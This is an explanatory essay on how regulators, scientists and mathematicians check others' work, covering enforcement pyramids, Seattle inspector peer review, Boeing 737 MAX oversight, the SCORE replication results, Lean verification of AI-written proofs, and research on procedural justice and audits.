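Most regulators deal with businesses that are already open, and must decide what to do when they find a fault. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which draws on game theory and studies of regulators around the world, recommends starting gently and escalating only if the firm does not respond. It presents the possible responses as a pyramid, with the most common at the base. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes the steps. An official first explains the purpose of the rule, then moves to warning letters or civil penalties, and finally to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence.

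Suppose a restaurant owner needs to spend $3,000 on a new refrigerator. If the inspector can only give advice, he can ignore her. If she can only close the restaurant for good, he may still do nothing, because he doubts that she would put twenty people out of work over a refrigerator. But if she can send a letter, then impose a $1,000 fine, then a $5,000 fine, then a week's closure, and finally take away the licence, each step is only slightly harsher than the one before, so he can believe that she will take it. He can also see that holding out will cost more than the refrigerator, so he buys one after the first conversation. The power to take away the licence matters even if she never uses it, because without it an owner who refused to pay his fines would have nothing more to fear.

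An inspector who finds a fault could fine the business owner on the first visit, but he may not have known the rule, and a fine could teach him to hide the next fault from her. Talking to him first helps her find out whether he didn't know the rule or is unwilling to follow it. It also costs little, which leaves money for the few cases that go to court. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) describes taxpayers who know that the authority can coerce them but mostly comply after persuasion and education. Braithwaite adds that the authority should return to milder measures once they cooperate.

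The enforcement pyramid works only if the regulator can afford to impose the severe penalties at the top. John Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economies*, acknowledges that such penalties are expensive and that poorer countries mostly have less capacity to regulate. A regulator with few intermediate penalties can also struggle to punish smaller violations. The pollution regulator in Gujarat often threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit tenfold but seldom punished those slightly above it, perhaps because closure would have been disproportionate.

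Regulators have also struggled to escalate in practice, according to *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013). The paper suggests that the pyramid appeals to them partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want. An inspector can justify continued friendly advice as the first stage of the pyramid.

The best evidence for inspections with graded consequences comes from Kenya. In *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger grouped all 1,348 health facilities in three counties into 273 local markets and randomly chose which markets would get a new inspection regime. Under the new regime, inspectors recommended either closure or a timetable for improvements, depending on what they found. Compliance with patient safety measures rose in public facilities and rose more in private ones. But the trial compared this regime only with the old one, so it cannot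 show whether starting gently works better than punishing at once.

### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

The pyramid depends on inspectors noticing violations and writing them down. Ho cites a study of forty nuclear safety inspectors in which the share of violations they detected ranged from under 10% to over 60%. In Seattle, two food inspectors watched a restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and could not agree whether this was a violation.

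*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial with the public health department of Seattle and King County. The trial assigned half of the county's food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week inspecting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, outside both inspectors' usual areas. They took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately, and compared results. The group also met weekly to discuss the most confusing rules, and the department wrote guidance on them. The other inspectors worked as before.

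In a trial that Ho ran with Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, paired inspectors disagreed in 60% of their visits. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, specify that the inspectors cited major items differently, even when they agreed about the risk from the food. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to apply the health code, which adding a second inspector would not resolve unless the two discussed it afterwards.

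Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review had raised the number of violations detected by 17% to 19%. The increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anything, so the differences between inspectors also shrank. More citations do not necessarily make inspections more accurate, since an inspector can be too strict, and no one knew the correct score for each kitchen. But if the lenient inspectors had been overlooking real faults, one would expect them to move closer to their colleagues, as they did.

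Inspectors in the programme recorded their own answers before hearing their partner's, a condition that most double-checks in the children's hospital did not meet. The programme also gave them something they could use in later inspections, whereas the Board's judges received memos about single drafts. Elias (2017), in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, puts the extra time at 44 hours per inspector, or about 2% of a working year. The county later made peer review routine for all its food inspectors.

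Substantial differences between inspectors remained, and a later reform worked against the earlier one. In 2017 the county began requiring restaurants to display a safety rating. Ho and Elias report no appreciable effect on foodborne illness after 18 months. But inspectors cited fewer critical violations once their findings affected the displayed rating, since it is harder to write a citation that drives away customers than one that only the department reads.

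It is unclear how far the trial's success would carry over to other agencies. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, call it the only randomised trial of peer review in a government agency. They tentatively conclude that continuous methods such as peer review and monitoring work better than audits and appeals after the event. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, later tested a form of peer review at the US patent office, where the benefits were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier writers had expected. Pairing inspectors also does little about corruption where it is widespread, because a randomly chosen partner might well be taking money too. In 1988 and 1989, 46 current and former New York health inspectors, from a department that employed about 70, pleaded guilty to or were convicted of extortion.

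### Capture and the Boeing 737 MAX

A captured regulator has come to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribes, because officials may hope for a job in the industry, depend on it for information, or come to see problems as its engineers do. Cooperative enforcement creates more opportunities for capture, and Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give public interest groups a role in regulation partly as a safeguard. Funding can also influence regulators. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's review work, although these companies can't switch to a more lenient agency the way a company can switch auditors.

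The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new airliner design before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, and the law has long allowed it to appoint people in the industry to check on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing selected, paid and managed the employees who acted for the FAA, while the agency supervised the arrangement as a whole. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016 the agency had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the MAX met FAA safety rules.

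The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down again. MCAS was originally meant to act only in rare conditions at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA that detailed the change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

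Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would counter an MCAS malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators later found that several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this test but did not report it to the agency. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. It persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

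In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA told pilots how to respond. Its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and it did not carry passengers again until December 2020.

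Capture explains only part of this. The congressional investigators found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. But in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and officials who wanted only to protect passengers could have fallen for it too. The FAA had delegated so much that it no longer knew the design well enough to ask the right questions.

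The FAA took back the final sign-off of each new MAX in 2019, and Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical design features before testing the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

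These reforms dealt mainly with design, but the next failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, though nobody died. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed.

The FAA could hardly threaten to shut down Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners, so the harshest penalty in its enforcement pyramid was not very credible. It used an intermediate penalty instead, capping production of the MAX at 38 a month, and raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. The cap probably worried Boeing more than the $3.1 million in fines the FAA proposed in September 2025, which equals about 25 minutes of the company's 2024 revenue. The FAA alleged, among other violations, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for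 the FAA to sign off a plane that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

The FAA still delegates to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed the company's authority for three years, until mid-2028. That September it also began sharing the final sign-off of new MAX planes with Boeing, each issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The agency could compare the faults that Boeing's employees report in their weeks with those its own inspectors find in theirs. The comparison would be more reliable if Boeing didn't know in advance whose week it was.

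## Replication and proof checking: trusting results without trusting authors

The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX but knew too little about its design. Scientists are in nearly the opposite position. A chemist's rivals may understand her experiment as well as she does, but they can't inspect her laboratory or fine her for a careless measurement. They can only test her claim themselves and decline to believe it until it passes.

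In a 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton called scientists' habit of checking one another's results "organized skepticism" and counted it among the norms of science. Fraud seemed to him rarer in science than in other occupations. He knew of no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people, so he attributed the difference to how science is organized. Scientists publish results that others can verify, and fellow experts, many of them competitors, examine them closely. Colleagues can then believe a finding without judging the author's character. But finding few frauds is reassuring only if people do check, and Merton had no figures on how often they did.

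### Reading, rerunning and repeating a study

The first check is usually peer review, in which a journal's editor sends a manuscript to a few experts, who advise on whether to publish it. Reviewers can notice a missing control group or a conclusion that goes further than the evidence, but they seldom see the raw data. They work from the author's account of the study, much as auditors work from a company's records, so they can't detect an experiment that the author ran and left out, and they will rarely recognise competently invented data.

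Reviewers also miss many errors that are visible in the paper itself. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in a paper and sent it to about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found 2.6 of the nine on average, and training made little difference. If three such reviewers missed errors independently, together they would catch 64% of them. The real share is probably lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

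Once a study is out, other researchers can rerun it or repeat it. The best recent evidence on how studies fare comes from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of test:

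| Check | What the second team does | How often the result held up |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Repeats the same analysis on the same data | 74% of 143 papers, at least approximately |
| Robustness test | Analyses the same data in another reasonable way | 74% of reanalyses, covering 100 papers, reached the same conclusion |
| Replication | Tests the same question with new data | 49% of 164 papers |

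Reproduction should be the easiest test to pass, since a careful author's data and code should give the published numbers again. But the data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers in one SCORE sample. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely. When the team checking a paper had to rebuild the data from public sources such as a census, the figures fell to 38% and 11%. Some of those failures may be the checking team's own, because it had to guess at steps the author never described. Readers still could not verify those results, and Merton's explanation for scientists' honesty assumes that results can be verified. Many journals have since begun to require authors to share data and code.

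An author who tries ten analyses and reports the most flattering one can still pass a reproduction test. Robustness tests address this problem by varying the choices analysts make, such as whether to drop people who rushed through a questionnaire or whether to adjust for age. SCORE had at least five independent analysts make these choices afresh for each paper. About a quarter of the reanalyses found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Only 34% found an effect of nearly the same size as the original.

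Neither test can detect a fault in the data. If a survey reached only people who answer unknown callers, every analyst works from the same skewed sample. Similarly, rerunning an AI model on the same case file repeats any errors in the file. Someone has to collect new data to find such a fault.

### What happened when researchers repeated 274 claims

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. In 151 cases (55.1%), the new study found the same pattern and the result was statistically significant, which means chance would rarely produce it. Some papers supplied several claims, and the success rate was 49.3% when each paper was counted once. In about one paper in ten, the new result was significant but contradicted the original.

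If the original effects had been as large as reported, a typical replication would have had a 99.6% chance of detecting them. The replications usually found much smaller effects, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with another, so this share fell from about 6% to 1%.

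Much of the shrinkage could happen without misconduct. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and a study has 206 participants, the median for the originals. By the usual test, its result is significant only if the observed correlation reaches about 0.14. That will happen about 30% of the time, and each time the study will overstate the effect. If journals publish only the significant results, the published correlations will average about 0.18. In this example, this selection accounts for roughly half of the gap between 0.10 and 0.25. Authors who choose favourable analyses could account for some of the rest.

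A failed replication can mean that an effect doesn't exist or that it is too small to detect reliably. A replication with 545 participants, the median in SCORE, would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time, so some of the effects that failed to replicate probably exist but are too small to matter much.

The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates between 28.6% and 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest comes from counting a replication as a failure whenever the original effect lies outside the replication's margin of error, even if the new effect is larger. Any single replication rate relies on one of these definitions, and the common one, a significant effect in the same direction, gives a rate in the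 middle of the range.

A replication can also fail because circumstances have changed. A 2009 study showed Americans material about President Obama, and Tyner and colleagues ask whether someone repeating it should use Obama again or the current president. The answer depends on what the original researchers thought they were testing. Even a successful replication can repeat the original study's error. If coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, a study that ignores smoking will link coffee to lung cancer every time somebody runs it.

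Most claims are never tested this way. SCORE randomly selected 1,500 papers as eligible for replication, but teams started on only 198 and finished 164, largely because of time, cost and a shortage of skilled people. The 49% is therefore not a safe estimate for social science as a whole, and nobody knows whether studies that are cheaper to repeat are more reliable. Readers cannot substitute an easier check, because SCORE's researchers found that different measures of credibility were only weakly related. Expert forecasts would help more. Two methods of pooling people's predictions were right about 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science, whereas none of the programme's three automated methods was consistently effective. A funder could use the human forecasts to pick doubtful claims for replication, as audit inspectors pick risky files, but would still need a random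 sample to learn the overall error rate.

### Accepting papers before the results exist

Replication finds exaggerated claims after journals have published them, whereas registered reports change which papers journals select. An author submits the question, method and analysis plan before collecting any data, when reviewers can still improve the design. If the reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the author follows the plan. A positive finding then no longer helps the author get published, much as auditors in the Gujarat experiment stopped gaining from a favourable reading once the factory no longer chose or paid them.

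In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many registered reports repeat studies that somebody already doubts, which lowers their rate of positive results. But even among those that tested new ideas, only half the results were positive.

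The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. Researchers commonly plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study met that standard, 80% of the results would be positive. Authors must therefore have left many failures unpublished, or made them positive by changing the analysis or the hypothesis. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference comes from the format, because authors choose the format and may do so when they are unsure of the answer.

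*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023, seemed to show how well rigorous methods work. John Protzko and colleagues had four laboratories make 16 new discoveries and repeat one another's experiments. The laboratories used large samples, shared their materials, and preregistered their studies by filing a dated plan before seeing the data. Preregistration alone is weaker than a registered report, because the journal still decides whether to publish after seeing the results. The replications succeeded 86% of the time.

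The authors stated in the paper that they had preregistered their analyses. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, checked the plans on file and found that they did not cover the central analysis. The project was originally designed to test whether effects shrink as researchers repeat a study. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors concluded that the authors had misstated the project's purpose and had chosen some measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that their statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed the other criticisms. One author, Brian Nosek, had co-founded the Center for Open Science and was a leader of SCORE.

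Rigorous methods may still raise replication rates, and the 16 discoveries may be sound. But a filed plan protects readers only if somebody compares it with the finished paper, even when the authors have a reputation for rigour, as these did. The journal's reviewers had let the false statement through, but outsiders could make the comparison without the authors' help because the plans were on file.

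### How a proof checker works

A referee can in principle check an entire mathematical proof at a desk, without a laboratory or a survey. In practice, referees struggle to check long proofs completely. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were "99%" sure of it.

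The number theorist Kevin Buzzard complained in 2019, in Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, that mathematicians accept long proofs because respected "elders" have cited them. He believed that no human knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even a proof's author may be unsure of it. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, finished a proof so convoluted that he thought he might have missed something. Quanta (2021) reported that he asked Buzzard whether a computer could check it, and that the check succeeded.

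A proof checker removes the need to trust anybody in this chain. The author, a person or an AI model, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, rewrites 2a + 2b as 2(a + b), and concludes that the sum is twice a whole number. The checker confirms that a rule permits the rewriting, then checks the next step. Checking takes no insight, and the checker rejects the proof if any step fails.

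Lean, the most widely used checker for new mathematics, splits the work between two programs. A large one translates the author's shorthand into elementary steps, and a small one, the kernel, verifies them. The kernel checks every step, even if the large program contains mistakes or the author is lying. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, which experts can read line by line.

A sound kernel would catch every invalid proof, a higher rate than any audit or inspection described so far. It can also reject a good argument that is written down incompletely, but this does little harm because the theorem stays unproved only until the author fills the gap. Unlike an overzealous appeal tribunal, the kernel never replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

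### Proofs from authors nobody has to believe

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table of 13 rows, each formula has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported that both companies also published versions in Lean.

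Anthropic's 70-page paper credits an internal Claude model as its author. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." By the standards of peer review, that would be a reason to withhold belief, especially since Anthropic benefits from its model's fame. But three independently written programs had accepted the proof, according to Root.cz. A mathematician who distrusts both Anthropic and Claude can download the files and run the check herself.

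AI-written mathematics is less dependable without this step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, only some of which had Lean versions. The next day it withdrew three of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated one argument and two others built on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Three is a small share of 722, but readers could not have known in advance which three to disbelieve. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, because the company has withheld it while a committee of five physicists studies it.

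The kernel can have faults too. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits described a flaw in Lean that let a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The usual defence is to run several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to contain the same bug (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

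That defence mattered two months later, on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no readable explanation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it with Lean 4.33.1, one of the affected versions, according to his log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's approval alone would therefore have left some doubt, but independently written kernels also accepted the proof, one of them in under 28 minutes.

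Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool that uses the same family of models as the proof's author. This would be uncomfortable if his were the only test, but the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same file for the kernels to check. The checkers ran on a copy that contained no executable code, in case someone had hidden a malicious program in the original. Two of the kernels come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Another program has to check that formal proof, so it shortens the chain of guards from Hurwicz's lecture but does not eliminate it.

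The same statement congratulated Alpöge warmly. Nobody suspected him of planting malicious code, and the precaution was no more an insult to him than an annual audit is to an honest finance director.

### What people still have to check

A kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement in the file, but not that the statement means what its author says it means. For example, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some natural number equals itself minus one. The proof is valid, but most readers would misunderstand the result. An author can also make a theorem empty by assuming too much. Every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square, for instance, but only because there are no even primes greater than two.

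One commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, thought a Lean proof was more likely to go wrong because of a wrongly coded statement than because of a bug in the software. That danger was small for the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge used a statement that others had written and experts had already examined, taken from Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib. The community put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that his proof proved exactly that statement. When a theorem relies on dozens of new definitions, people have much more to read, and an expert who skims them could approve the wrong theorem.

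The written paper may need a separate check. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. It published a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore holds, but anyone who studies the paper is reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

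Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general, so no program can always translate such prose faithfully. A number theorist can still confirm that one short formula expresses the Riemann hypothesis, which is why it helps to keep the statement short even when the proof runs to millions of lines.

Mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as believe it, and once a kernel has checked it, they have a reason to try. OpenAI's October batch included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, at first found the paper unreadable without AI help. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes in *Podcast about the Topic* how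 she spent weeks studying it with colleagues and an AI model until she could lecture on it. Few experts would put that much work into a baffling paper from an unknown author if it might contain a fatal error on the last page. No comparable explanation of the Riemann proof exists yet. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote in a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, will wait for formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

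### Why few decisions about people can have a proof

Public offices can also use formal verification for some of their work. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta mentions researchers in France who used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Suppose a rule pays $100 a month for each child who lives with the claimant. A proof can establish that the program pays the right amount for every number of children an official could enter, whereas an auditor who samples payments tests only some of those numbers.

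But somebody has to enter the number. If a child spends alternate weeks with each parent, officials may disagree about where she lives, and a parent may lie about it. The proof starts from whatever number is in the file, so it can no more detect a false entry than a financial auditor can detect a forged invoice by checking the arithmetic.

For many decisions, nobody can write down the statement to prove. A disability benefit may depend on whether someone is able to work, and two careful doctors can read the same records and disagree. The Board of Veterans' Appeals could not settle what counts as an adequate explanation, although its judges and the court above them were applying the same law. A legislature could replace "able to work" with a list of measurements, such as how much weight the claimant can lift, and a program could then apply the list without error. Some people who cannot work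 would still fail to qualify, and a proof that the program had followed the list would give them no grounds for appeal.

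## Whether checks raise trust or wear it away

A check's effect on errors is separate from its effect on trust, and most experiments so far have measured only the first. A claimant who fails the weight-lifting test on such a list may still feel that the office treated her fairly if an official heard her out and explained the rule, while another may feel cheated by a correct decision. The Board of Veterans' Appeals used its accuracy rate to reassure Congress while its reviews made no appreciable difference in court.

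### Losing a case and accepting the result

The American psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that whether people accept a judge's decision depends more on how the judge treated them than on whether they won. Tyler (2007), in *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?*, names four things people look for: a chance to tell their side, a neutral decision-maker who applies the rules consistently, polite treatment that respects their rights, and signs that the authority means well. Psychologists call this procedural justice. If Tyler is right, even people who lose an appeal may trust the system more because they were able to appeal.

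Men charged with serious crimes are a hard test of the theory because they have a great deal to lose. *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* (Casper, Tyler and Fisher, 1988) draws on interviews with 628 such men in Baltimore, Detroit and Phoenix. Casper interviewed them soon after their arrest and again when their cases ended. The analysis covers the 411 who were convicted, about half of whom went to jail or prison. Sixteen questions measured how fair the process had seemed, such as whether the man's lawyer had listened to him and whether the judge had been unbiased. In answer to a separate question, 55% said they had been treated fairly overall.

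Among men with similar sentences, those who viewed the process one standard deviation more favorably rated overall fairness 0.40 standard deviations higher, on average. The coefficient for sentence length was 0.19, compared with 0.40 for the men's view of the process. Among the men who were locked up, the coefficients were 0.17 for sentence length and 0.45 for their view of the process.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking whether the judge was fair is close to asking whether you were treated fairly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes may predict other attitudes better than sentence length does, and they decline to conclude that the process mattered more than the sentence. But a man's view of the process also predicted whether he thought his sentence was about right (0.23, against 0.11 for its length), and those two questions overlap less.

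The men with longer sentences also thought the process less fair. Sentence length was the strongest of ten possible influences, so some men may have inferred from a long sentence that the judge was biased. Men who had pleaded guilty, usually after a bargain with the prosecutor, thought the process as fair as did men who had gone through a trial with evidence and arguments. More time with a lawyer and decent treatment by the police at the arrest both made the process seem fairer. All ten influences together explained only 26% of the variation in perceived fairness, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to earn trust by adding a formal safeguard.

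Tyler reports much stronger results from 1,656 interviews in Oakland and Los Angeles with people who had recently dealt with the police or a court. Among those who had been to court, perceived procedural justice and trust in the judge explained 79% of the variation in deference to the judge's decision. Adding people's views of the outcome raised this only to 82%, and whether the outcome had favoured them had no significant effect. However, the measure of deference included how much people liked, respected and were satisfied with the judge. People who like a judge will tend to answer all of these questions favourably, including those about procedural justice and trust, which probably accounts for part of the 79%.

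### Does fair treatment cause the acceptance?

A better procedure increases acceptance only if people notice that it is fairer and this makes them more willing to accept the result. If a reform raises perceived fairness by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4, the reform raises acceptance by only 0.12. Surveys like Tyler's measure only the second step, from perceived fairness to acceptance.

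*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) tested both steps together by changing the procedure itself in a series of Swedish experiments. In some of them, school classes received about $290 on average and had to choose between giving it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. The researchers drew lots to determine how each class would decide, for example by a vote that was or was not fairly run. Across the experiments, people's acceptance depended overwhelmingly on whether they got the outcome they wanted. On this account, people value fair procedures, but governments can gain little acceptance for a policy by improving them.

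These experiments concerned decisions that bind a whole group. They are evidence against the idea that a government can get drivers to accept a new road tax by consulting them first. They are weaker evidence about decisions on individual cases, such as a disability claim, where the claimant wants someone to listen to her. Most earlier research examined decisions of this second kind.

A trial with the police comes closer to that kind of encounter. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 120 high-crime street segments in three American cities to officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice or to officers without it. Observers who did not know which officers had been trained rode along and rated the trained ones as fairer, by 0.39 standard deviations. Residents of the trained officers' streets became less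 likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force. But the trial found no significant improvement in police legitimacy, meaning how far residents thought the police deserved to be obeyed.

*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a review of 28 studies of such training that found a similar pattern. Training raised the odds that people were satisfied with or confident in the police by 75%. It raised the odds that people saw the police as legitimate by 58%, but this estimate came from only seven evaluations and could be due to chance, so an effect on legitimacy is neither proven nor ruled out. Another review, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, makes only modest predictions about whether fair treatment leads people to obey the law, and argues that fair treatment is valuable in its own right.

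Fair treatment may win acceptance without making decisions any better. MacCoun, in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. Studies in many countries have found that people care about the process even when they lose, and this leaves them open to manipulation. An appeal tribunal that listened kindly to every claimant but upheld every refusal might leave claimants more content without correcting any errors.

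### Audits that certify paperwork

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that much auditing reassures outsiders by checking an organisation's monitoring systems instead of its work. He calls this "the control of control". From the 1980s, British governments extended audits from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and the police. An accountant can check an invoice against a delivery but has nothing to check a lecture against, so he checks that the university has a system for monitoring lectures and that its files show the staff using it.

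A university can respond to an audit by setting up an office that produces good files while the lecturers carry on as before. The audit then certifies the paperwork and affects little else. Alternatively, the lecturers may change their teaching to leave better records, for instance by replacing a discussion with a list of learning outcomes. The audit then changes the work, but for the auditor's convenience. Power calls such audits rituals of verification. He argues that they persist despite their failures because people usually respond to the collapse of an audited organisation by demanding more auditing.

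Power supports this with history and institutions' own documents, but he does not count how many audits are rituals. The pollution audits in Gujarat closely fitted his description under the old rules, but auditors reported far more truthfully under the new ones. An audit can therefore stop being a ritual if its designers change who pays the auditors and who checks their work. The backchecks required something that could be measured again, though, so Power's argument is more persuasive about work such as teaching, where there may be nothing to remeasure.

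### The work that checking displaces

The philosopher Onora O'Neill took up Power's argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) is mainly about what the new audits and targets did to the professionals under them. Police officers had to prepare each case so elaborately that they prepared fewer cases. Doctors spent time on records they could have spent listening to patients. Targets also rewarded the wrong work. A school could improve its results by choosing an easier examination board, and a hospital could shorten its waiting list by favouring quick procedures over urgent ones. The public then blamed teachers and doctors for chasing targets the government had set.

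O'Neill adds that two decades of growing accountability had not revived public trust, and that reports of mistrust had grown. This is the weaker part of her case. Rising mistrust may have led governments to demand more checks, rather than the other way round. She also argues in the same lectures that opinion polls are poor evidence of mistrust, because people who tell pollsters they distrust an industry keep buying its products. If she is right, polls cannot show that audits reduced trust. She answers that she is judging the reforms by their own standard, since their supporters had promised that trust would recover.

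Her point about lost time does not depend on polls. She offers examples instead of measurements, but the time nurses spent on double-checks in the children's hospital was measured. The checks had no detectable effect on errors, and the nurses could have spent that time with patients.

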